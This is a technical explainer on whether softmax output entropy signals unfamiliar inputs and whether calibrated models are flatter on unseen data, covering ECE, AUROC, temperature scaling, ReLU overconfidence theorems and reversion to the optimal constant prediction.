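# Output Entropy as a Sign of Unfamiliar Inputs in Fine-Tuned Language Models, and Whether Calibrated Models Are Flatter on Unseen Data

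## Entropy, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Output entropy measures how widely a machine-learning model spreads its probability over the possible outputs for one input. A language model, for example, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all of the probability, and high when the probability is spread over thousands of tokens. Many researchers interpret high entropy as a sign that an input is unlike the training data, and they expect the sign to be more reliable in a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. An operator who interprets entropy this way can route high-entropy questions to a person, and engineers who have tried to remove some piece of knowledge from a model can look for high entropy as evidence that it is gone.

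### From logits to a predictive distribution

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of K classes. For each input its last layer produces K real numbers, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If four classes have logits 5, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 159.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a predictive distribution of 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which most work on classifiers treats as the model's confidence.

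Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so 105, 102, 101 and 100 give the same four probabilities as 5, 2, 1 and 0. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that softmax probabilities are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. Given a photograph of a truck, a classifier of four dog breeds still outputs four probabilities that sum to one.

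A language model does the same computation at every position, with the vocabulary as its list of classes. It computes a distribution over the next token from the prompt and all tokens so far, picks a token, appends it and repeats. A ten-token answer therefore has ten distributions and ten entropies, and it matters a good deal which one a researcher uses. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". Only the last word contains the fact. If the entropy rose by 4 nats at that position and stayed the same at the other nine, the average over the answer would rise by only 0.4 nats.

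### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For the four-way example above, the terms are 0.067, 0.142, 0.069 and 0.032, so the entropy is 0.31 nats. The second most likely class contributes more than the most likely one, despite having under 5% of the probability. A uniform distribution over four classes has entropy ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the maximum for four classes, and one over a 128,000-token vocabulary has entropy ln 128,000 = 11.8 nats.

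A distribution with an entropy of H nats is as spread out as an even choice among e^H outputs, so 0.31 nats corresponds to about 1.4 options and 1.39 nats to four. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 1.39 nats is equivalent to an even choice among just four of them, and most people would still call that distribution peaked. Maximum entropy increases with vocabulary size, so *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) divides entropy by its maximum before comparing models with vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

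Entropy and MSP usually move together, but not always. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.24 nats. In practice, the difference between the two measures has often been small. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried both MSP and the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. That divergence equals log K − H, so it ranks inputs as entropy does, and its detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

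### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this at every value of p with finite data, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin. Here are 100 invented predictions:

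| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.08. This model is overconfident in its upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest. ECE treats both kinds of error the same way.

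ECE uses only the probability of the top output, whereas entropy depends on the probabilities of all outputs, so ECE doesn't distinguish between the two distributions above with MSP 0.5. Calibration is also formally defined over a particular joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the same model can have a low ECE on one source of inputs and a high ECE on another.

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a small older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by making its outputs more peaked. Overconfidence has persisted in language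 models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies it as the main calibration failure of a preference-tuned version of Mistral-7B on test inputs from a shifted distribution. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data.

For language models, "calibrated" has a second meaning. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. Base models are not entropy calibrated, because their entropy per token rises as a generation gets longer, while their loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. A long generation can therefore have high entropy for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, and in the largest models it lowers it too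 far. Elsewhere, "calibrated" nearly always means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Unseen, out-of-distribution and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 of its X-rays and holds out another 1,000 from the same machines. The held-out X-rays are unseen, since the classifier never trained on them, but they are in-distribution because they come from the same source. An X-ray from another hospital with different machines is both unseen and out-of-distribution (OOD). If the classifier generalises well, its outputs on the held-out X-rays should look much like its outputs on the training set, without a large rise in entropy.

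OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives unseen dog breeds as a near-OOD case for a classifier of other breeds, because they are new classes in the same domain. Far-OOD inputs come from a different domain, such as vehicles for a classifier of animals.

Developers pretrain most language models in use on a very broad body of text, then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller, more specialised set, often of instructions and answers. An input can be unfamiliar relative to one of these training distributions but not the other. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report that models tend to give plausible but false answers to inputs outside the pretraining distribution, and nonsensical answers to inputs outside the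 fine-tuning distribution. Kang and colleagues use "unfamiliar" only for queries that resemble the fine-tuning data in style but need concepts the pretrained model lacks.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, built a dataset that shows all of these distinctions. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 kinds of fact, tested it on held-out questions about the same 12, and kept 7 further kinds as an OOD test set. To check what the model could answer before fine-tuning, they put each question in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the most likely answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions. One was "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model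 answered Louisiana and New Mexico. Held-out questions about unknown facts are in-distribution for fine-tuning but unfamiliar from pretraining, and the reverse can be true of questions from the 7 reserved kinds.

Researchers use such tests to measure familiarity because, as Zhao notes, the contents of the pretraining mixture are usually unknown. For multiple-choice questions, however, Kang and colleagues score unfamiliarity by how little probability the pretrained model gives the correct answer. A flat distribution automatically gets a fairly high score, so this measure builds in some link between unfamiliarity and entropy.

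### From a score to a detector

To detect OOD inputs with entropy, one picks a threshold and flags every input above it. Take ten invented entropy values, in nats:

- In-distribution: 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6
- OOD: 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.9, 2.4

An entropy threshold of 1.0 flags three of the five OOD inputs and wrongly flags one in-distribution input, which has an entropy of 1.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 flags a fourth OOD input but adds a second false alarm. Raising it to 1.7 removes the false alarms but flags only two OOD inputs.

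The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the five OOD values, from lowest to highest, exceed 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the five in-distribution values. The OOD value is therefore higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. More than a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order, even though average entropy is nearly twice as high in the OOD group (1.32 nats) as in the in-distribution group (0.70 nats).

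AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs, so it can be high even when a model is very confident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%, even though the images contained no digits. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher. A detector with a respectable AUROC can also be useless as an alarm when OOD inputs are rare. At the same rates as above, a threshold of 1.0 applied to 1,000 inputs, 10 of them OOD, would catch 6 of the 10 and raise 198 false alarms.

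### Forget, seen and unseen data

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace the demand for it to copyright disputes and to privacy law such as the European Union's right to erasure. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set, or seen data. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one retrained without the forget set. Retraining is usually too expensive, so researchers often compare the forget set with unseen data instead, but they define unseen data in different ways. TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, has a split with 400 pairs to forget and 3,600 to retain, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use questions about real authors and world facts as its held-out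 probes. Those questions are not in the fine-tuning data, but their subjects probably appeared in pretraining. Xu and colleagues write fictitious questions, whose answers no model could have learned. *LoTUS* (2025), an unlearning method for image classifiers, assumes unseen images from the same distribution as the forget set, so if the forget set contains cats, the unseen set should too. There is no reason to expect a model's output entropy to be the same on these three kinds of unseen data.

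### Three claims in one

The idea that a calibrated model gives flatter outputs on unfamiliar inputs combines three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

1. The flattening claim: on average, predictive distributions have higher entropy on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
2. The calibration claim: this rise is larger in better-calibrated models.
3. The detection claim: the rise is large and regular enough to tell, for a single input, whether it is unfamiliar.

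Work on unlearning often assumes that a model's output distribution is flatter on unfamiliar data. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) states as a working rule that data a model has seen give low entropy, and that unseen or unlearned data give high entropy. Xu and colleagues measured entropy at the tokens that carry the answer and found that it was substantially higher in their original model for fictitious facts than for memorised ones. The claim requires only that entropy rise. The distribution need not become uniform, and Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that it seldom does.

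*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the intuition behind the calibration claim with an idealised calibrated learner. This learner reproduces the answer to every fact in its training data and, for facts absent from that data, either abstains or guesses uniformly among the candidates. If it had to guess an unknown birthday from 365 candidates without abstaining, its entropy would be 5.9 nats, compared with zero for a memorised birthday. Other calibrated learners may behave differently. "Flatter" is also ambiguous, since a model can have higher entropy on unfamiliar inputs without having a larger rise from familiar ones. If model A's entropy rises from 0.3 nats on familiar inputs to 0.9 on unfamiliar ones, and model B's rises from 0.8 to 1.2, B is flatter on the unfamiliar inputs, but A shows the larger rise, which is what would make entropy informative about familiarity.

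Detection has the strictest requirements. The ten invented values easily satisfy the flattening claim, but a detector based on them would perform poorly. Familiar inputs can also have high entropy, for example when a sentence has many good continuations, and a detector could mistake them for unfamiliar ones.

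## What calibration implies about unseen inputs

Calibration is defined relative to one distribution of inputs. A classifier calibrated on one hospital's X-rays can output anything on another hospital's X-rays and still be calibrated on the first hospital's. The definition of calibration therefore doesn't imply that calibrated models have flatter output distributions on unseen data. That claim needs further assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, the number of possible outputs and the network itself.

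### Calibration on one distribution and on two

Suppose a model is calibrated on a distribution P, and let A be a set of inputs that never occur under P. Changing the model's outputs on A doesn't affect its confidence or accuracy under P, so it stays calibrated on P whether those outputs are all uniform or all put 0.999 on one class. Zhao uses such a set to prove a limit on accuracy. If two problems are identical outside A but have opposite labels inside it, no learner trained only on data from P can do well on both. A model with confidence 0.999 on A might be almost perfectly calibrated there in one problem and as overconfident as possible in the other.

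Architecture and training determine a real network's outputs on A, but a low ECE on P is not evidence about what those outputs are. Guo and colleagues state that their calibration methods assume training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

Suppose the model is also calibrated on a shifted distribution Q. Averaging P(correct | confidence = p) = p over all values of p shows that mean confidence on Q equals accuracy on Q. If accuracy falls from 0.90 on P to 0.60 on Q, mean confidence must fall by the same amount. This is probably the soundest version of the intuition behind the calibration claim, but it assumes that the model stays calibrated on Q and that accuracy is lower there. Either assumption can fail. Models usually don't stay calibrated after a shift, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which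 both calibration and accuracy deteriorated. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always harder. If Q consists of easy questions in an unfamiliar format, a model calibrated on both distributions should be more confident on Q than on P.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) defines a well-calibrated classifier as one whose confidence is low whenever the input is OOD or the prediction is wrong. This makes the claim that calibrated models are flatter on unseen data nearly true by definition, but it also means that a low ECE on ordinary test data is not enough to show that a model is well-calibrated.

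A classifier that must choose among K known classes is wrong on every input from a new class, so calibration on these inputs would require a confidence of zero. This is impossible because the largest of K probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/K. With ten classes, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by at least 0.1, even if every output is uniform. With 1,000 classes, the minimum gap is only 0.001, and a model's outputs would have to be very flat to come close to it.

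*SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela et al., 2022) attributes part of the problem to softmax having no outcome for "none of these". It instead computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and defines confidence in a class as the probability that it applies and the others don't. If four classes each get 0.05, the confidence in each is 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 0.04, and the probability that no class applies is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With four classes, the highest softmax probability can't be below 0.25. A language model is less constrained than an image classifier because it can usually write the right answer, or "I don't know", using its vocabulary. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions needn't be zero, so it could in principle be calibrated on them.

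### From lower confidence to higher entropy

Even where confidence does fall, entropy may not rise. Let m be the probability of the top output, and suppose m is at least 1/2. One can think of drawing an output in two steps. The first settles whether it is the top output, which has the binary entropy h(m) = −m log m − (1−m) log(1−m). With probability 1−m, a second step picks one of the other K−1 outputs, and this choice has an entropy somewhere between 0 and log(K−1). Therefore

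h(m) ≤ H ≤ h(m) + (1−m) log(K−1)

Entropy is at its lowest when a single runner-up has all of the remaining probability, and at its highest when the other K−1 outputs share it equally. In nats, the limits are:

| Top probability m | Lowest entropy | Highest, K = 4 | Highest, K = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 6.57 |

With four classes, any distribution with m = 0.6 has higher entropy than any distribution with m = 0.9. The entropy ranges for m = 0.6 and m = 0.5 overlap, though. If a model's output changes from (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13) to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), its confidence falls, but so does its entropy, from 1.11 to 0.69 nats.

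Mean confidence also limits mean entropy, because entropy is never below 2 ln 2 × (1−m), about 1.39 × (1−m), and its upper limit is a concave function of m. If a four-class model is calibrated on both P and Q, and its accuracy falls from 0.9 on P to 0.6 on Q, its mean entropy must rise from at most 0.43 nats to at least 0.55. A fall to 0.7 would not guarantee a rise.

The guarantee doesn't hold for a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Mean entropy at a mean confidence of 0.9 can be as high as 1.50 nats, so confidence could fall to 0.6 while entropy also fell by more than half. This might happen if the model put most of its probability on one word for familiar prompts and spread the rest over thousands of rare alternatives, but split its probability between just two words for unfamiliar prompts. Calibration alone doesn't rule this out, and how often real models behave this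 way is an empirical question.

### A calibrated model that detects nothing

Consider a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies, say (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). It always predicts the most common class with confidence 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so its ECE is zero. This output is the constant prediction that minimises training loss. Its entropy is 1.28 nats on every input, so every comparison between an OOD and an in-distribution input is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

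Even a classifier that is accurate on known classes can be calibrated without having higher output entropy on unseen inputs. Suppose half of a test set comes from known classes, on which the classifier is right 90% of the time, and half comes from new classes, on which it is always wrong, so its overall accuracy is 45%. If it gives its top class a probability of 0.45 on every input and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, it is calibrated on this test set, OOD inputs included. But its entropy is the same on every input, so using entropy to detect the OOD inputs gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

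Conversely, a badly calibrated model can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly, because calibration depends on the values of its probabilities, while AUROC depends only on how its entropy ranks the inputs. For example, a model might have an entropy of 0.01 nats on every familiar input and 0.02 nats on every unfamiliar one. It would be nearly certain of every prediction, and probably overconfident on both kinds of input, but a threshold of 0.015 nats would separate them without error.

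### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides every logit by one positive number T. With T = 2, the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The top probability drops from 0.93 to 0.69, and entropy rises from 0.31 to 0.93 nats. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Every output approaches the uniform distribution as T grows, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero (assuming there is no tie).

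Entropy rises steadily between these extremes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof using the inverse temperature β = 1/T:

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the model's distribution over classes. A variance can't be negative, so raising T (lowering β) never lowers the entropy of a prediction.

People usually choose T by minimising the log loss on held-out labelled data. Mattei and Loureiro's formula for the gradient shows that, at the minimum, the average entropy of the predictions equals their average log loss. If an overconfident model has a mean entropy of 0.2 nats and a mean loss of 0.5, fitting T raises the entropy and usually lowers the loss until the two meet. Another method picks T so that mean confidence equals accuracy. Both methods use the held-out data to set a single number, which then applies to every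 input, including inputs unlike any in the held-out set. If a very accurate classifier gets every held-out example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that fitting T on a small held-out set then makes overconfidence worse.

The method works well on ordinary test data. Guo and colleagues report that it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

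With two classes, this improvement can't change the detection AUROC. The top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two logits, and entropy always falls as the top probability rises. An input with a larger gap therefore has lower entropy at every temperature. For example, gaps of 4 and 2 give entropies of 0.09 and 0.37 nats at T = 1, and 0.37 and 0.58 at T = 2. The order is the same at both temperatures, so the AUROC is too. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the same property for a score based on the probability of a given label. Temperature can still change which inputs a fixed threshold flags. A threshold of 0.3 nats flags only the second input at T = 1 but both at T = 2.

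With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reverse how two inputs rank by entropy. Suppose there are ten classes. Input A has two logits at 0 and eight at −10, so the model splits nearly all the probability evenly between two classes. Input B has one logit at 0 and nine at −3, so one class is clearly the most likely and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine.

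| | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | Top probability of A | Top probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A detector based on entropy treats B as the less familiar input at T = 1 and A as the less familiar one at T = 0.5, with the switch at about T = 0.74. Lowering the temperature makes B's tail negligible but leaves A's top two logits tied. At very high temperatures, entropy ranks inputs by the overall spread of their logits, while at very low ones it depends mostly on the gap between the top two. MSP and entropy also disagree in the table at T = 1, where B has both the higher top probability and the higher entropy.

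Changing the temperature T can change MSP rankings as well. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose confidences are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38 at T = 1. The second image ranks above the first at T = 0.3 (0.77 against 0.59) and just below the third at T = 3.

Sources disagree about how much this matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar three-class example but argues that re-ranking can affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs. Its condition covers pairs whose confidences are exactly tied at the new temperature. That seems too narrow, because two inputs swap ranks if their confidences cross at a temperature between the old and new ones, and such pairs needn't be rare. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats the sensitivity as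 a serious problem, because rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing accuracy, and no scale is the natural choice. In either case, fitting T does not favour changes that move unfamiliar inputs up the ranking, since the held-out set normally contains no such inputs.

In a language model, raising T raises the entropy of every next-token distribution for a given context, but it also changes which contexts the model generates, so the entropy of whole sequences can fall. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which the more likely first token (probability 0.51) is followed by a nearly even choice of second token, and the other by a nearly certain one. By their formulas, raising T from 0.1 to 0.33 makes the less likely first token more common, which lowers the entropy of the whole sequence from 1.08 to 1.06 nats. They leave open whether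 this matters in real models. Measuring entropy at a fixed position in a fixed text avoids the problem.

### Why ReLU classifiers become confident far from the data

Calibration doesn't determine a model's outputs on inputs far from the training data, but the architecture may. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of classifiers, the output becomes more peaked and confidence approaches 1 as an input moves far enough from the data in almost any direction.

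The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, max(0, t), including those with convolutions, skip connections and pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region its logits are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves outward along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. The gaps between logits grow linearly with α, and softmax depends only on those gaps. If the products v_k · x for three classes are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the constants a_k are zero, the top probability is 0.44 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α =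 10. At α = 100 it differs from 1 by about one part in ten trillion. Entropy falls from 1.07 nats to 0.21 and then to nearly zero.

The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, since the logits of two classes with the same row would differ by a constant however large α became. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't change the result, because dividing the logits by T only means that α has to be about T times larger to reach the same confidence.

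They checked the result by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. This is the theorem's main limitation, because real images have bounded pixel values and α can't grow without limit. Still, when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the normally trained classifiers were over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of it.

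Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. Far from all the training points, every logit approaches zero, so the output approaches uniform. A ReLU network and a radial basis function network could have the same ECE on the training distribution but behave in opposite ways far from it.

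Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to inputs in which only one feature becomes extreme, such as a single lab value in a patient's record. They proved that if V has no zero entries in the final region, MSP, entropy and two other uncertainty measures converge to fixed values as that feature grows. If the entries of V for that feature also differ between classes, a single network's confidence converges to 1.

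Averaging several networks doesn't restore a signal that grows with distance. If three of five networks end up certain of one class and the other two of another, their average prediction is (0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.67 nats, and it stays there however extreme the feature becomes. That entropy might be high enough to trigger an alarm, so convergence to a fixed score doesn't by itself prove that detection fails, but it does show that entropy eventually stops tracking distance. The assumption about zero entries can also fail, particularly where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. About 6% of the plotted points in the paper's two-dimensional example violated it.

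### What carries over to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share only part of this structure. Their last layer is linear and a softmax follows it, so confidence still depends on gaps between logits. Most of the other assumptions fail:

- Inputs are discrete. Nobody can multiply a token by 100, and with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length there are only finitely many possible prompts. Ulmer and Cinà note that their limit argument isn't available for discrete features.
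- The network is not piecewise linear. Attention multiplies activations together and applies softmax inside the network, and many transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU in place of ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.
- Activations don't grow without limit. Most large language models rescale the activation vector to a roughly fixed length just before the last layer.

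The rescaling matters most because it stops activations from growing without limit. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proves that if a network with a linear last layer approaches a confidence of 1 as its input grows, at least one activation feeding that layer must go to infinity. With normalised activations, confidence therefore has a ceiling below 1. The paper also cites experiments on tabular data in which transformers suffered only marginally from this kind of overconfidence.

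However, the ceiling can be very high. The gap between two logits is at most the length of the normalised vector times the distance between the two tokens' output weights. If this allowed one token to be 20 above each of the other 127,999, the top probability would be 0.9997 and the entropy about 0.006 nats. The proof that a model must become certain on remote inputs therefore doesn't apply with normalisation, but the model can still be nearly certain on an unfamiliar prompt if the resulting vector points almost directly at one token.

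## Experiments that move inputs away from the training data

Most unfamiliar inputs fall between those from the same source as the test set, which calibration covers, and those infinitely far from the training data, which the theorems about ReLU networks cover. To find out how models behave on these inputs, researchers train a model, freeze it and feed it inputs that differ from its training data to varying degrees.

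In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested small classifiers on inputs from outside the training distribution. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class an average probability of 0.72 on photographs of scenes, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated these from ordinary test images with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was also 0.95 for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews when the unfamiliar inputs were product reviews. The signal was weaker for inputs closer to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which resemble newswire more. The tagger's average top probability on weblogs was 0.93.

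### Reversion to the optimal constant prediction

A drop in confidence is compatible with many different output distributions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that outputs move towards one in particular, the optimal constant prediction. (Kang also led the 2024 study of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.) They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

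| Training data | Shifted inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial corruptions | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet-50 |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet-50 |
| BREEDS, two datasets | Same classes, new subclasses | ResNet-18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
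| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |

DistilBERT is a small transformer that reads text, and the other networks are convolutional. Kang and colleagues used three losses, each with its own optimal constant. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the constant is the class frequencies. For networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, by outputting a mean and a variance under a Gaussian loss, the constant is the mean and variance of all the training labels. For networks that predict the reward for each possible action under a squared-error loss, the constant is the average reward of each action.

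Kang and colleagues measured how far a test set had moved from the training data by training a second, simpler model to tell the two apart. The OOD score is the average probability this discriminator gives to the correct answer on the shifted inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the discriminator is always certain and right. The score doesn't measure difficulty. The paper notes that a subset of the training data with one conspicuous feature would score high even though the model being tested handles it well.

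For the classifiers, they measured the distance between a prediction p and the class frequencies π by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖π) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / π_k)

If all K classes are equally common, this divergence is again log K − H(p), so when it falls, entropy rises by the same amount. With ten classes, a fall in divergence from 2.2 to 1.2 nats means that entropy has risen from 0.1 to 1.1 nats.

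The distance to the optimal constant fell as the OOD score rose, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures. In the Gaussian models, the predicted variance grew as the inputs moved away from the training data. This is evidence against the explanation that OOD inputs simply produce smaller outputs, which would flatten a softmax whatever the training labels were.

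The evidence from text is weaker. It comes from one dataset, and Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only the OOD reviews that the model had misclassified. Even on ordinary test inputs, classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to separate correct from incorrect predictions on film reviews with an AUROC of 0.82. Some of the apparent reversion on Amazon reviews may therefore come from selecting errors. All the distances are also averages over whole test sets, so they support the flattening claim much more than the detection claim.

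### How the input's signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector that is the same for every input, and applies a nonlinear function. Kang and colleagues explain reversion as follows:

1. During training, the weight matrices come to respond mainly to a few directions, the ones that the features of training inputs occupy.
2. The features of an OOD input overlap less with these directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a shorter vector.
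3. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it again. If each of five layers passed on 20% less of an OOD signal than of a familiar one, only about a third would remain.
4. Near the output, the biases dominate, and the biases alone produce something close to the optimal constant.

They tested each step on a four-layer network given rotated digits and a ResNet-20 given noisy CIFAR-10 images. As rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the weights, and the signal in the later layers shrank. To test the last step, they computed the network's output when a late layer receives no signal. This output closely matched the optimal constant for both classification and reward prediction. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 given sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation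 or neither.

The theoretical support is narrower. Kang and colleagues analysed two-class ReLU networks trained with infinitesimally small steps. When these networks are deep and wide enough, each weight matrix comes close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single direction. They proved that if OOD features have almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. The theorem assumes this condition, and the evidence that real OOD inputs meet it comes from the measurements.

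A second result is that, after training, a bias added to the last layer is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have roughly the same class mix as the whole training set.

### Inputs that move away from the default

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first was digits altered adversarially, by changing the pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. These digits were more OOD than ordinary test digits, but the classifier's outputs were further from the class frequencies. The second was the age model's response to impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Blurring the faces moved the model's predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise moved them away. The model predicted higher ages as the noise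 increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

In both cases the internal features grew instead of shrinking. This fits the proposed mechanism but undermines any general rule that stranger inputs give flatter outputs. Flatness seems to depend on how strongly an input activates the features the network has learned, and a very strange input can activate them more strongly than a normal one. Earlier analyses similarly linked overconfidence on OOD inputs to the dominant low-rank components of features and weights. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) builds on those analyses by learning corrections to those weight components, which improved detection by MSP in a ResNet-50.

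### Flat only if the training labels were balanced

When a model's output on an unfamiliar input fully reverts to the class frequencies in the training data, it has the same entropy as those frequencies. If half of the training labels are positive and half negative, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes. With a 95/5 split it is only 0.20 nats, and the model gives the common class a probability of 0.95.

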